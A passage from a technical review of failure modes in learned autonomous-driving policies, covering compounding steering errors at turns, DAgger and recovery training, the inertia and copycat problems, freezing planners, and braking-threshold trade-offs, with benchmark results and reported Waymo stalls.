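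The reply is convincing for recorded scenes, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Poh and colleagues didn't include DrivoR in the repeat or run the generated views. DrivoR is probably affected too, since in the main experiment it lost 9.1 points at visited places in Pittsburgh and 1.4 elsewhere in the city. That suggests the choice of test scenes explains more of the disagreement than the choice of model. The earlier test may also be noisy, because it started from only 174 recorded scenes in Pittsburgh, and removing relevant training data would not normally raise a score. Poh and colleagues leave open whether memorised places affect scores on generated views.

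### Bending the road ahead

Researchers can also keep the place and change the road's shape. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, did this to test trajectory predictors, which forecast where a vehicle will go. The predictors received a map and two seconds of a vehicle's movement, and forecast the next three seconds. Like a self-driving car, they had to work out from the road ahead where a vehicle can go, though they didn't control one.

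The method bends the map while leaving the road behind the vehicle, and its first few metres ahead, unchanged. With x as the distance ahead and y as the position to the side, each point on the road moves to:

new y = y + f(x − b)

Here b is 5 metres, and f is zero until the road passes that point. Different choices of f produce a single bend, two opposite bends in a row, or a road that ripples from side to side. In one example, the road shifts 2 metres sideways over the first 10 metres of the bend, then continues straight at about 31° to its original direction.

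A bend that no car could take at the recorded speed would be an unfair test, so Bahari and colleagues slowed the vehicle where necessary to √(μgR), the highest speed at which its tyres can hold a curve. R is the curve's radius, g is gravitational acceleration, and μ is the friction coefficient, which they took as 0.7. For a radius of 20 metres, the limit is about 42 km/h.

For each scene, the researchers searched for the bend that sent most of the predicted path off the road. On the original roads, paths from the three learned predictors left the road in only 1 or 2% of scenes. On the bent roads, this rose to 66% for LaneGCN, 63% for WIMP and 82% for DATF. A simple rule-based predictor that followed the centre of the lane stayed on the road in almost every scene, so the bends were drivable.

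These rates describe the worst bend that the search could find, and a car in a new city would mostly meet easier roads. But Bahari and colleagues searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for roads with similar shapes, and found real places where LaneGCN's prediction also left the road.

The researchers then trained LaneGCN further on a mixture of original and bent roads. Its off-road rate fell from 66% to 46% on the hardest bends and from 35% to 21% on a milder set, while its accuracy on the original roads stayed the same. The extra training helped, but LaneGCN still predicted paths that left the road in nearly half of the hardest scenes, so it hadn't learned to follow roads in general.

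Bahari and colleagues suspected that the predictors mostly continued the vehicle's past movement, which usually works because most recorded vehicles are going straight or already turning. In *Stay on Track*, Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) looked for a remedy and found that removing the past movement from the input didn't help. On double bends, LaneGCN gave a total probability of 64% to paths that left the road, which rose to 69% without the past movement.

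Changing the coordinates worked much better. Hallgarten and colleagues described every position by its distance along a lane and its offset to the side, so continuing straight meant following the lane round the bend. The off-road probability on double bends fell from 63.9% to 3.5%, but predictions on the original roads became slightly less accurate. The predictor then depends on the map and on picking the right lane. Most of the remaining failures came from picking the wrong lanes, for example when a vehicle had just passed a fork.

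### Roundabouts

Roundabouts are common, but they are rare in much of the data that researchers train on. *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Capasso, Bacchiani and Molinari, 2020) reports an early test of a learned policy on an unfamiliar roundabout. The policy learned to enter a single simulated roundabout with three entries, where it crashed in 1.1% of runs. It crashed in 8.5% of runs on a second roundabout with a different shape and number of entries. The second roundabout was also larger and had up to 20 other vehicles instead of 8, so the heavier traffic may account for part of the increase. Some of what the policy learned still carried over, because choosing actions at random led to a crash in 27% of runs on the second roundabout.

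More varied training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of the same policy drive among one another. The drivers practised on road layouts from 10,000 recorded scenes, then drove 10,000 new ones. They reached 99.8% of their goals, with a collision rate of 0.44% and a 0.31% rate of leaving the road. They received the road layout directly instead of having to recognise it from camera images, and they met no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

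Even so, at least one driver failed in about 9% of the new scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues examined the worst 0.5% of the 10,000 scenes for each type of failure, or 50 scenes per type. Roundabouts made up 15% of the 50 scenes with the highest collision rates, which is only seven or eight scenes. Calculating a failure rate for roundabouts would also require knowing how many were in the whole test. Other hard scenes had tight corners, narrow lane entries or car parks, and large vehicles struggled most.

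The same team tried fine-tuning the drivers on another rare task, reaching a goal behind the car. In the 13 scenes the team built for this, the drivers at first reached only 53.5% of their goals. After 15 minutes of extra training on those scenes, the drivers reached every goal. They were tested on the same scenes they trained on, so the result shows how quickly a policy can learn a rare manoeuvre, but not whether it could repeat it on another road.

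## Small steering errors that grow inside a turn

A learned policy can also fail a right-angle turn on an ordinary road, even when the route command is sensible. The usual explanation is compounding error.

### How an error compounds

Suppose a car whose driving policy was trained to imitate human drivers enters a left turn pointing two degrees too far to the right. The drivers in the training data were rarely in that position, so the policy has few examples of how to recover, and its next plan corrects too little. The car drifts wider, into a position even rarer in the training data, and the plan after that is worse. On a straight road the car often has time to recover, but inside a junction the far kerb may be only a few metres away.

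Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on how bad this can get:

J(copy) ≤ J(driver) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a drive of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. ε is the probability that the copy acts differently from the driver at any one step, measured in the situations the driver gets into. The copy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε. In the worst case, every step after that mistake also goes wrong, which contributes a second factor of up to T.

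A 10-second turn with 10 decisions a second involves 100 decisions. With an ε of 0.1%, the copy would make an average of 0.1 mistakes per turn if mistakes stayed isolated, but the bound allows up to 10.

Some later theoretical results are better than this worst case, and others are worse. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, with the right training loss, the error of a copy of a consistent expert can grow in proportion to T instead of T². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that such results require matching the expert more exactly than is possible when the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle. It constructs control problems in which small disturbances die out by themselves, and proves that the error of any smooth, deterministic copy can still grow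 exponentially with the length of the task. Those problems are artificial, and driving may be easier. The same paper proves that plain copying works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, but recordings of careful drivers probably aren't.

### Supplying the missing situations

One remedy is to train on recovery data, examples in which the car starts out of position and returns to its usual path. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports that the designers of PilotNet, an early Nvidia steering network, added shifted and rotated camera views for this purpose. Bansal and colleagues took recorded drives, displaced the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60° at the midpoint, then fitted a smooth path back to the original route. They tested their models on 20 approaches to a curve, each starting with the car out of position.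 The model trained by imitation alone failed to recover in any of them. Adding recovery data let the model handle the slower half of the approaches, and the versions that also gave more weight to penalties for collisions and leaving the road handled all 20. The imitation-only model drove much worse than the final one, even though it had a smaller open-loop error on ordinary recorded drives.

The other standard remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross and colleagues introduced:

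1. An expert drives, and engineers train a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives and makes its own mistakes.
3. The expert labels every situation the policy reached with the action it would have taken there.
4. Engineers add these examples to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

Leaving aside a small constant, the bound then becomes:

J(copy) ≤ J(driver) + uTε

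Here ε is the error rate in the situations the policy reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. With a u of 5, the bound for the 10-second turn falls from 10 to 0.5. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also notes that the bound assumes a policy can reach a low error in the situations it visits, and doesn't guarantee good performance from finite data.

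Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track floating in space, where a kart that steers badly falls off. Training on more laps driven by a person didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed a recovery. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second game, the program trained only to copy the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

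### How six models drove 269 turns

The LaWanle benchmark from Gao and colleagues is the most detailed study so far of how end-to-end models fail at turns. It contains 269 turns from three photorealistic simulators: 57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM. Each is a left or right turn of about 90° at a crossroads or T-junction.

The average pass rate was 36%, but rates differed widely between the six models and between the simulators. Five of the models were mentioned above. The sixth, Alpamayo 1.5, is a vision-language-action model from Nvidia that writes a sentence of reasoning before each plan.

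| Driver | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM | Most common failure on HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% | Left the road |
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% | Left the road |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% | Did not take the turn |
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% | Did not take the turn |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% | Stalled |
| garage | 54% | 41% | 51% | Left the road |
| Recorded human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% | Hit other traffic |

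Most of the human drivers' failures are artefacts of the tests. In Odyssey, a corner of the car went up to 0.78 metres outside the mapped drivable area, which ends short of the kerb. In HUGSIM, the replayed car couldn't yield to vehicles the simulator had added.

The NAVSIM turns, on which plans from four of these models succeeded 86 to 95% of the time, are easier than they look. In about half of them, the car is already turning when the test starts, and nearly every plan continues the turn. Each plan also starts from a position that a human driver reached, so a model's earlier errors can't affect it.

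The next table breaks down the six models' failed turns. The last three rows are approximate because they are sums of each model's rounded figures.

| How the turn failed | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 38% | 39% | 48% |
| At-fault collision with a vehicle | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Did not take the turn | 18% | 10% | 20% |
| Stalled | 14% | 5% | 17% |
| Never reached the junction | 20% | 35% | 5% |

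Other traffic plays a small part. In HUGSIM, 95% of road departures were contacts with something stationary beside the road, including parked cars. In Odyssey, most of the unreached junctions were missed because the simulator had already ended the drive when the car left its route, usually at an earlier junction, so one bad turn can count several times.

Some of these models have trouble specifically with turning. In Odyssey, the models garage, WA-JEPA and DrivoR completed 87 to 91% of straight stretches as long as a typical turn. UniAD and AutoVLA completed only 54% and 67%, so they have trouble even on straight roads.

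Compounding error doesn't explain every failure in the table. WA-JEPA mostly doesn't respond to the route command. DrivoR follows it only at low speed, and its median speed was 31 km/h when it reached the HUGSIM junctions where it failed to turn. When Gao and colleagues fed it a false speed of about 7 km/h on 110 of those turns, it turned in 63 cases and completed 33.

### Where good and bad runs separate

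In HUGSIM, each model drove every turn from eight slightly different starts. Most of the starts were 25 metres before the junction, and some of these moved the car half a metre to one side, turned it by 3°, or changed its speed slightly. Most models had mixed results on between 23 and 41% of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others.

The car's behaviour on the approach didn't predict which starts would fail. By 10 metres before the junction, the models had corrected most of the differences in heading and speed, and four in five starts were within 2° of the successful runs' heading. Two in five of those still failed. Gao and colleagues also paired failed runs with successful runs of the same turn. At any point on the approach, the failed run was further off the human driver's heading in about half of the pairs, as expected by chance. Five metres into the junction, it was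 further off in 82% of them.

The results partly fit the textbook account, in which small errors carry a car into unfamiliar positions where it plans worse. When garage planned from positions the human driver had reached inside AlpaSim's junctions, its plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path 2 to 3% of the time. When it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving, that rose to 12%. But the bad plans began while the cars were still near familiar positions. In failed turns, the car was typically 0.2 to 0.5 metres from the human path when it made its first bad plan, closer than the typical distance of about 0.8 metres in clean turns.

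### Turning the car, then turning the plan

Gao and colleagues tested whether a heading error causes failures by rotating the car 4° as it entered the junction, using turns that each model normally passed. Garage failed 3 of 17 turns and the team's own policy failed 5 of 27 when the rotation pointed the car towards the inside of the turn. WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44 when the rotation pointed it towards the outside. Rotating the car in the opposite direction for each model caused no failures, and a 2° rotation caused almost none.

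For comparison, moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. This comparison is weak because a car pointing 4° off course is 35 centimetres to one side after 5 metres if nothing corrects it. The result therefore doesn't show that heading matters more than position.

The second experiment used turns that a model normally failed. Each plan was rotated by the car's current heading error, measured against the human path, before the car carried it out. The median correction was 0.7° in AlpaSim and 1.8° in Odyssey. This fixed about half of the 71 failed turns, including 7 of garage's 10 in AlpaSim, 9 of 19 for the team's policy, and 20 of 42 for three models in Odyssey. Rotations of the same size in a random direction fixed 3 of the 71. Correcting the sideways position as well didn't fix any more. The method helps explain the failures, but a real car couldn't use it because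 it has no human path to compare itself with. The Odyssey turns were also ones where the car had run wide, an error that a heading correction should be good at fixing.

A bad plan lasting half a second is enough to produce an error of this size. When the researchers substituted one inside the junction, the car ended up 3 to 6° off in heading and at most 10 centimetres out of place. When the bad plan aimed at the inside of the turn, garage failed 6 of 16 turns and the team's policy failed 11 of 27.

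The team also tested other explanations. Faster replanning and a more accurate route fixed few more turns than a dummy change did, and flaws in the simulated images didn't make garage's plans worse. Entry speed could still be a cause. The controller also affects the result, so a pass rate measures the model and the controller together. When the team took 12 Odyssey turns that its policy had driven cleanly and swapped in a controller similar to AlpaSim's, only 6 stayed clean.

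### Teaching a lane-keeping model to turn

Gao and colleagues then trained a policy to turn. They started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but isn't designed to turn at junctions. They kept its image-processing network unchanged and trained about 5% of the parameters. The original model passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. Training on recorded human drives raised this to 51%, and five subsequent rounds of DAgger in AlpaSim raised it to 76%. The final policy had not trained in Odyssey or HUGSIM, but it passed 56% of the turns in Odyssey, up from 11% for the original model, and 47% in HUGSIM, up from 3%.

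*Lao Siji*, a companion paper (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), describes the expert in this DAgger training as a program that knows the map and roughly where in the lane the human driver stayed. It draws a smooth path back over 2 to 3 seconds from wherever the policy has taken the car. It gives no label if the car is more than 5 metres or 60° off, or if getting back would require too sharp a swerve. AlpaSim's full set has 433 scenes, most of which are not turns. The number that ended with the car leaving the road or its route fell from 132 for the original model to 56 after the first stage and 16 after the second.

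The second stage included more than these labels, so the researchers retrained the policy without them. The share of turns it passed fell by 9 to 15 percentage points in each simulator, so the labels account for only part of the 25-point gain in AlpaSim. A rule-based speed controller added in the same stage improved the overall AlpaSim score but made no clear difference to turns. In Odyssey, most of the second stage's benefit came from reaching more junctions. On turns that the policy reached both after the first stage and after the second, its pass rate rose by only 2 points, which could be chance.

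A separate team, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), found in *OPTED* that the method helps other models. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning in a simple simulator without images, then used it to label the situations that two camera-based models reached in AlpaSim. The scores below are out of 100 and cover whole scenes, not only turns. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from the recorded path.

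| Extra training | Transfuser | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| Recorded human drives | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Model drives, but returns to the recorded path when it strays | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| Model drives freely, expert labels what it reaches | 41.8 | 37.1 |

Training on recorded drives alone made Transfuser worse, even though its plans then matched human driving more closely. The last two rows are harder to compare because the methods differ in label quality as well as in where the car goes. Adding a limit on combined braking and cornering to the controller raised VaVAM's final score from 37.1 to 50.6 without any change to the model.

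### Why more recovery data did not help

If small heading errors at the junction cause failures, training on those errors should help. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained their finished policy further. They pushed the car off its line at junctions in the training scenes and labelled the way back from 9,091 of the resulting positions. These examples made up a quarter of the data for the further training. They also trained a control version for just as long without these examples.

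The policy learned to make the kind of recovery shown in the examples. On 27 AlpaSim turns where the researchers pushed the car, it recovered cleanly in 23, compared with 14 for the control. On turns without a push, it did no better than the control in any simulator, and its pass rate in HUGSIM was 17 points lower.

The retrained policy seems to have learned to steer back to the route line it was given, instead of to the road in the images. When the researchers moved that line sideways by 1.75 metres, the policy's plan moved by 38% of the shift, compared with 17% for the control. Steering to the line works if the line follows the lane, but Odyssey's route is metres off the lane at many corners. The retrained policy cleanly drove 2 of the 12 Odyssey turns that the original policy had, and 11 when it was given an accurate route.

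The team then made the route unreliable during the recovery training, so that the policy couldn't rely on it. That removed the extra dependence, and two policies trained this way had pass rates on Odyssey turns 8 and 9 points higher than the policies they had started from. But when the researchers trained the control for just as long, they found that most of the gain came from the extra training time.

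This result is consistent with the success that Bansal and colleagues had with recovery data. They compared their model with one trained without any recovery examples, whereas the openpilot-based policy had already trained on about 70,000 views from displaced positions and 273,000 labelled positions from its own driving. The later experiment shows only that adding more artificial pushes to that data didn't improve one model, and most versions were trained only once.

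### From ordinary turns to unusual ones

LaWanle contains no roundabouts, closed lanes or wide unmarked crossings, and its drivers are research models. Its HUGSIM turns come from only 22 places, and results vary greatly between them. The team's own policy passed 69% of its starts in scenes from one source dataset and 4% in scenes from another. The pass rates can't be applied to unusual junctions or robotaxis.

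The mechanism probably carries over to unusual junctions. If a model corrects a 4° error too weakly at an ordinary crossroads, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better on a road shape it has rarely seen, where it is also likely to make larger errors. Unusual layouts can also leave less room. For example, cones that narrow an exit by a metre can turn an otherwise harmless drift into a collision, which corresponds to a larger u in the DAgger bound.

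Training on the policy's own mistakes may help in such places. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) applied a version of this to SimLingo in CARLA. The resulting policy was competitive on Bench2Drive but much stronger on long routes and in conditions unlike the training data.

However, the method needs an expert that can supply the right path, and the one in *Lao Siji* takes its path from the map. If roadworks close the mapped lane, the expert's labels would steer the car into the closure, or the expert would produce no label if the simulator lists the cones as obstacles. The labels also don't cover braking, because *Lao Siji* trained only the steering and left braking to the original model and a set of fixed rules.

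## Why a learned driver stops without cause, or fails to stop

Poor steering caused many of the failed turns in the LaWanle tests, but 5 to 17% of the failures, depending on the simulator, ended in a stall. Learned policies also make the opposite mistake and drive into obstacles they had room to stop for. Both errors can come from a policy that relies too much on the car's own speed and too little on the road ahead.

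### A stopped car that stays stopped

If a human driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while a recorder saves ten frames a second, about 300 frames show the driver keeping the car still, and only one or two show the driver pressing the accelerator from a standstill. A policy trained on this recording can get nearly every frame right with the rule "if the speed is zero, stay at zero", without using the colour of the light, so a car that follows it may stop and never start again.

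Codevilla, López and colleagues named this kind of needless stop the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Their policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a route command, and learned from recordings of an expert program driving in one small town in the CARLA simulator. They counted a failed run as an inertia failure if the car had been standing still, without using the throttle, for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out.

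More training data made the problem worse. In an empty town and weather that were both new to the policy, a version trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its drives and ran out of time on 4%. A version trained on 100 hours completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. The extra hours mostly repeated common situations, so the policy learned more strongly that a stopped car stays stopped, without seeing much more variety.

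Although the 100-hour version stopped more, it also ran more red lights. In the same conditions, it crossed 78% of traffic lights on red, compared with 64% for the 10-hour version.

Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the image network to estimate the car's speed from the picture, which pushed it to learn visual signs of when a car should be moving. In the empty new town, this raised the share of completed drives from 66% to 90%. Some cars still stopped and never restarted.

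### Copying the previous action

The inertia problem is a form of causal confusion, in which a policy learns to act on something that accompanies the driver's action rather than on its cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a camera view that includes the dashboard. A light there comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a policy can predict braking from the light alone. On the road, it would brake only when the light was already on. The policy would drive better with the dashboard hidden, even though it would have less information.

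A record of the car's recent movement can mislead a policy in the same way. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V that compared a policy given the car's past positions with one that wasn't. The policy with the history predicted recorded driving better, but it covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, in which the misleading cue is the previous action. Repeating the previous action works well on recordings because a competent driver chose it. When the policy drives, it repeats its own actions instead, so it can stay stopped after a needless stop.

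Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested for copying in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*. They took 3,888 recorded scenes and gave the car extra destinations in each, such as a left turn where the human had gone straight. They kept the one second of movement before the test the same, so it no longer indicated where the car should go. The table shows how the resulting 9,096 runs ended.

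| Training | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road | "Stuck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Both | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

A run counts as "stuck" if the car did not reach the goal, collide or leave the road. This includes a car that drove to the wrong exit, so the 44.7% is not a stall rate. Some of these runs may have failed because the imitation planner never received the destination as an input. The test software only picked whichever of the planner's six proposed paths ended nearest to the goal.

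Adding reinforcement learning almost eliminated runs in which the car got stuck, but the share in which it crashed or left the road rose from about 25% to 49%. The reward function subtracted 0.1 for each step the car stood still, whereas Carton and colleagues' function rewarded a car even for standing in a junction. Even when Zhou and colleagues weighted collisions and road departures five times as heavily as progress, these failures ended about half of the runs.

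Newer end-to-end models also depend heavily on their speed input. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of one such model, VAD, on recorded drives. Its planned paths were on average 0.74 metres from the human driver's path. Setting the speed input to zero raised that distance to 6.94 metres and the collision rate from 0.4% to 4.0%.

Tang and colleagues then trained a version with added modules that estimate and remove what the general context alone would suggest. With the speed set to zero, this version's error rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres. They present the smaller rise as greater robustness, but the error still grew about ninefold, as it had without the modules. The reported errors don't show whether the plans were too short, so we can't tell whether a stopped car would have stayed stopped.

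### Hazards that are not there

A car can also stop for something harmless, such as a plastic bag or a parked car that it wrongly expects to pull out. The cause may be a detection error or another shortcut in the driving policy. Tang and colleagues suggest that if other cars in the training data brake mostly at junctions, a model could learn to slow down at every junction, including empty ones. They didn't measure this effect.

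*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much irrelevant objects affect SparseDrive's plans by removing one detected object at a time from 81 recorded frames and recording how far the plan moved. Removing an object that could affect the car, judging by its position, speed and type, moved the plan 9.5 times as far on average as removing one that could not. But removing the most influential irrelevant object in a frame typically moved the plan as far as removing an average relevant one. This overstates the problem, because it compares the highest of about 40 values with an average.

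The SparseDrive test didn't establish whether irrelevant objects made the car brake. Guo and colleagues do show a car travelling 23.0 metres instead of 35.9 because of harmless roadside objects, but that car used a toy planner they had programmed to brake for mailboxes and billboards. They also chose the scene where this braking made the most difference.

Sometimes the car stops for a real hazard but in a bad place. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo in Palo Alto that stopped in a crosswalk during a right turn to yield to a cyclist. The cyclist hit the side of the car and went to the hospital.

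### Repeated stalls in Culver City

In March 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly stalled at the junction of Washington and Robertson Boulevards in Culver City, California. According to FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*, over several days witnesses filmed cars that began a right turn, stopped and didn't move again, so drivers behind them had to change lanes to get past. Waymo had not replied to the station's questions, and the cause is not public.

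The stalls kept happening on the same turn, so something about the place probably contributed. FOX 11 mentions the kerb, pedestrian traffic and signal timing as possibilities, and some drivers blamed recent changes to the road. An error in Waymo's map could also cause stalls there. Or the cars might have stopped deliberately as a fallback. Video from outside the car isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

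Fortune (2025) reports that city officials had already raised concerns about robotaxis stopping abruptly for no clear reason before California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023.

### When every path looks blocked

A car can detect everything correctly and still find no path it considers safe. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. It arises when a planner allows for many possible movements by each nearby vehicle or pedestrian and rules out any path that one of them might cross. The further ahead it predicts, the more space each road user might occupy, until together they block every path and the car can only stand still.

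In an invented example, a car needs 5 seconds to turn left across traffic approaching at 15 metres per second, so a gap of 75 metres would be just long enough. As a precaution, the planner allows for any oncoming driver doing 20 metres per second, so it requires 100 metres. If traffic is steady and the gaps are all between 75 and 100 metres, the car never turns.

The planner errs partly by modelling other drivers as if they won't react to the car. Many would slow down for a car that had begun to turn, and human drivers count on this. A planner that predicts how others will respond to its own movement can find a way through, but moving is risky if they don't respond as predicted. Waiting is also risky if the car has already moved into the conflict area to look for a gap.

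### Two cautious cars

Two cautious cars can also block each other. If each predicts that the other is about to go, both wait. If both then predict that the other will yield, both start, detect a conflict and stop again. Two cars with the same software are especially prone to this, because they may wait for the same length of time. A fixed rule about who goes first would end the deadlock, and so would adding a small random delay to each car's wait.

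In August 2026, Miami New Times reported on a 21-second video of two Waymo cars stopped facing each other near Fifth Street and Alton Road in Miami Beach, while traffic built up behind one of them. The standoff ended when one car turned right. The date of the incident is unclear, and Waymo had not commented. The cars may have been waiting for each other, but we can't rule out from the video that one had stopped for an unrelated reason and the other was reacting to it.

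### Detecting an obstacle and hitting it

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, studied the opposite failure in Alpamayo 1.5, the Nvidia model that writes a sentence of reasoning before each plan. They built pairs of CARLA scenes in which the car was already moving. The two scenes in each pair were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. The model produced six plans for each scene, and the researchers counted a contact if the car's outline would overlap the obstacle's at any point along the plan.

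The contact rate was 58.1% at the six "seen" sites, which the team used to develop a detector described below, and 65.0% at six new ones. Alpamayo had not been adapted to either group, so the difference doesn't show that it drives worse in unfamiliar places. Some contacts were unavoidable. When the team gave the planning process the obstacle's exact position and pushed it to stop in time, 14.5% of plans at the seen sites still made contact, all in cases where the obstacle was only 8 metres away.

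A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal image data whether an obstacle was present. Yet every scene with an obstacle at 8 to 12 metres led to contact. At 8 metres, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late.

Cercola and colleagues then changed one input at a time in recorded drives to see what the plan depended on. Removing the data on the car's recent movement changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The written reasoning had even less effect than the cameras. In a separate CARLA test, the team turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

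This looks like the inertia problem, in which a stopped car fails to restart, except that here a moving car fails to stop. A policy that continues its past speed would cause both failures. The study didn't test whether Alpamayo has trouble restarting, so the link is only plausible.

The team also ran closed-loop tests in AlpaSim. In the first, they placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes, and the share of runs with a front collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. At the critical moments, gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 metres per second squared would have been enough to stop.

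The second test used vehicles already in the recorded scenes, so that none appeared where it didn't belong. In each of 38 scenes, a vehicle ahead either drove on as recorded or stopped at a point on its recorded path. Alpamayo never hit the vehicle when the vehicle drove on, but hit it in 42% of the runs when the vehicle stopped. In the 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid a collision, it slowed by about 2 metres per second on average and hit the vehicle in 13. When the team supplied the vehicle's exact position, there were no collisions, and the car typically stopped 18 metres short.

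Alpamayo can therefore stop safely, but it usually failed to turn the information it had into enough braking. Other models had related problems. Senna, which outputs decisions in words, chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes whether or not there was an obstacle. VaVAM was more likely to steer around obstacles, but it collided as often as Alpamayo in closed loop and left the road in most runs.

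### One threshold for both errors

A detector usually produces a score, and the car brakes if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real hazards but causes more needless stops, and raising it does the reverse.

Real hazards are rare, so most of a car's stops can be needless even if its detector is good. This table uses invented figures for a car that makes 10,000 crossings and has to stop for a real hazard in only one of them.

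| Threshold | Chance of catching the hazard | False-alarm rate | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | about 100 |
| Medium | 95% | 0.1% | about 10 |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | about 1 |

With the medium threshold, the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of clear crossings, but the car still makes about ten needless stops for each needed one.

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, M is the cost of failing to brake and F is the cost of a needless stop, braking is the better choice when:

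p × M > (1 − p) × F

If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard is above about 0.1%. But the harm of a needless stop depends on where it happens. A stop before the junction may only delay people, while one inside the conflict area can leave the car in the path of crossing traffic, so the right threshold may change as the car enters the junction. Needless braking can be serious enough to prompt a recall, as it did at the robotaxi company Cruise.

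An end-to-end model may have no explicit threshold that engineers can adjust, but it can still tend to stop too readily or not readily enough. Codevilla and colleagues trained two versions of their policy that differed only in the random numbers used in training. One had more collisions with other vehicles, and the other often stopped when there was no hazard.

A test that counts only collisions will favour a model that stops over one that keeps driving. In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues compared the original openpilot model with six others on HUGSIM. The original had the best collision score, but it often stalled and completed only 22% of its routes on average. Their adapted version completed 54%, with a slightly worse collision score.

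### Reducing both errors at once

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the system has to get better at telling real hazards from harmless scenes, or make better use of what it already detects.

Combining two detectors isn't enough. Cercola and colleagues tried triggering the brakes from Alpamayo's image data, from its written reasoning, or from either one. The image-based detector caught 71% of hazards and gave false alarms in 11% of ordinary scenes, a rate at which the car in the invented example would make about 1,100 needless stops. Braking when either source indicated a hazard raised the detection rate to 87%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 18%.

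The team's first detector for obstacle position used averages and other summaries of the whole image, which lose much of the information about where things are. At the new sites, it cut contacts from 65.0% to 28.6%. A second detector used the same image data but kept track of position within the image, and it cut contacts to 11.7%. Neither detector reduced the distance the car drove in clear scenes, so the second caught more hazards without a measured increase in needless braking.

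That result is encouraging, but it comes from only 12 clear scenes at the new sites. Even a perfect record in 12 scenes would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of over 20%. The detector also failed when the team moved it from CARLA to AlpaSim. After retraining there, it could tell a vehicle from an empty road but was worse at telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one, a weakness that would make a car brake for ordinary traffic. The closed-loop run without collisions avoided this problem because the researchers supplied the obstacle's position and told the system when to brake.

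A hand-written rule separate from the learned model can also help prevent collisions. The adapted openpilot model estimates the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and the rule uses those estimates to limit the car's speed. When Gao and colleagues removed the limit, at-fault front collisions in 433 AlpaSim scenes rose from 15 to 76, and the overall score fell from 0.91 to 0.76. The limit didn't raise the score by making the car stand still, because a car needs at least 80% of the human driver's progress for full marks.

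The rule helps less with crossing traffic, which matters more at junctions. Across three versions of the model, nine of the ten front collisions in left turns were with crossing or oncoming vehicles. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the human driver's timing was known, the car arrived earlier than the human had, typically by 2 seconds. The team never trained the car to slow down, and sometimes trained it to speed up, because the original model tended to drift to a stop. Gao and colleagues suspect that this training contributed to the early arrivals. It can't be the only cause, since there were also 15 front collisions before that stage of training.

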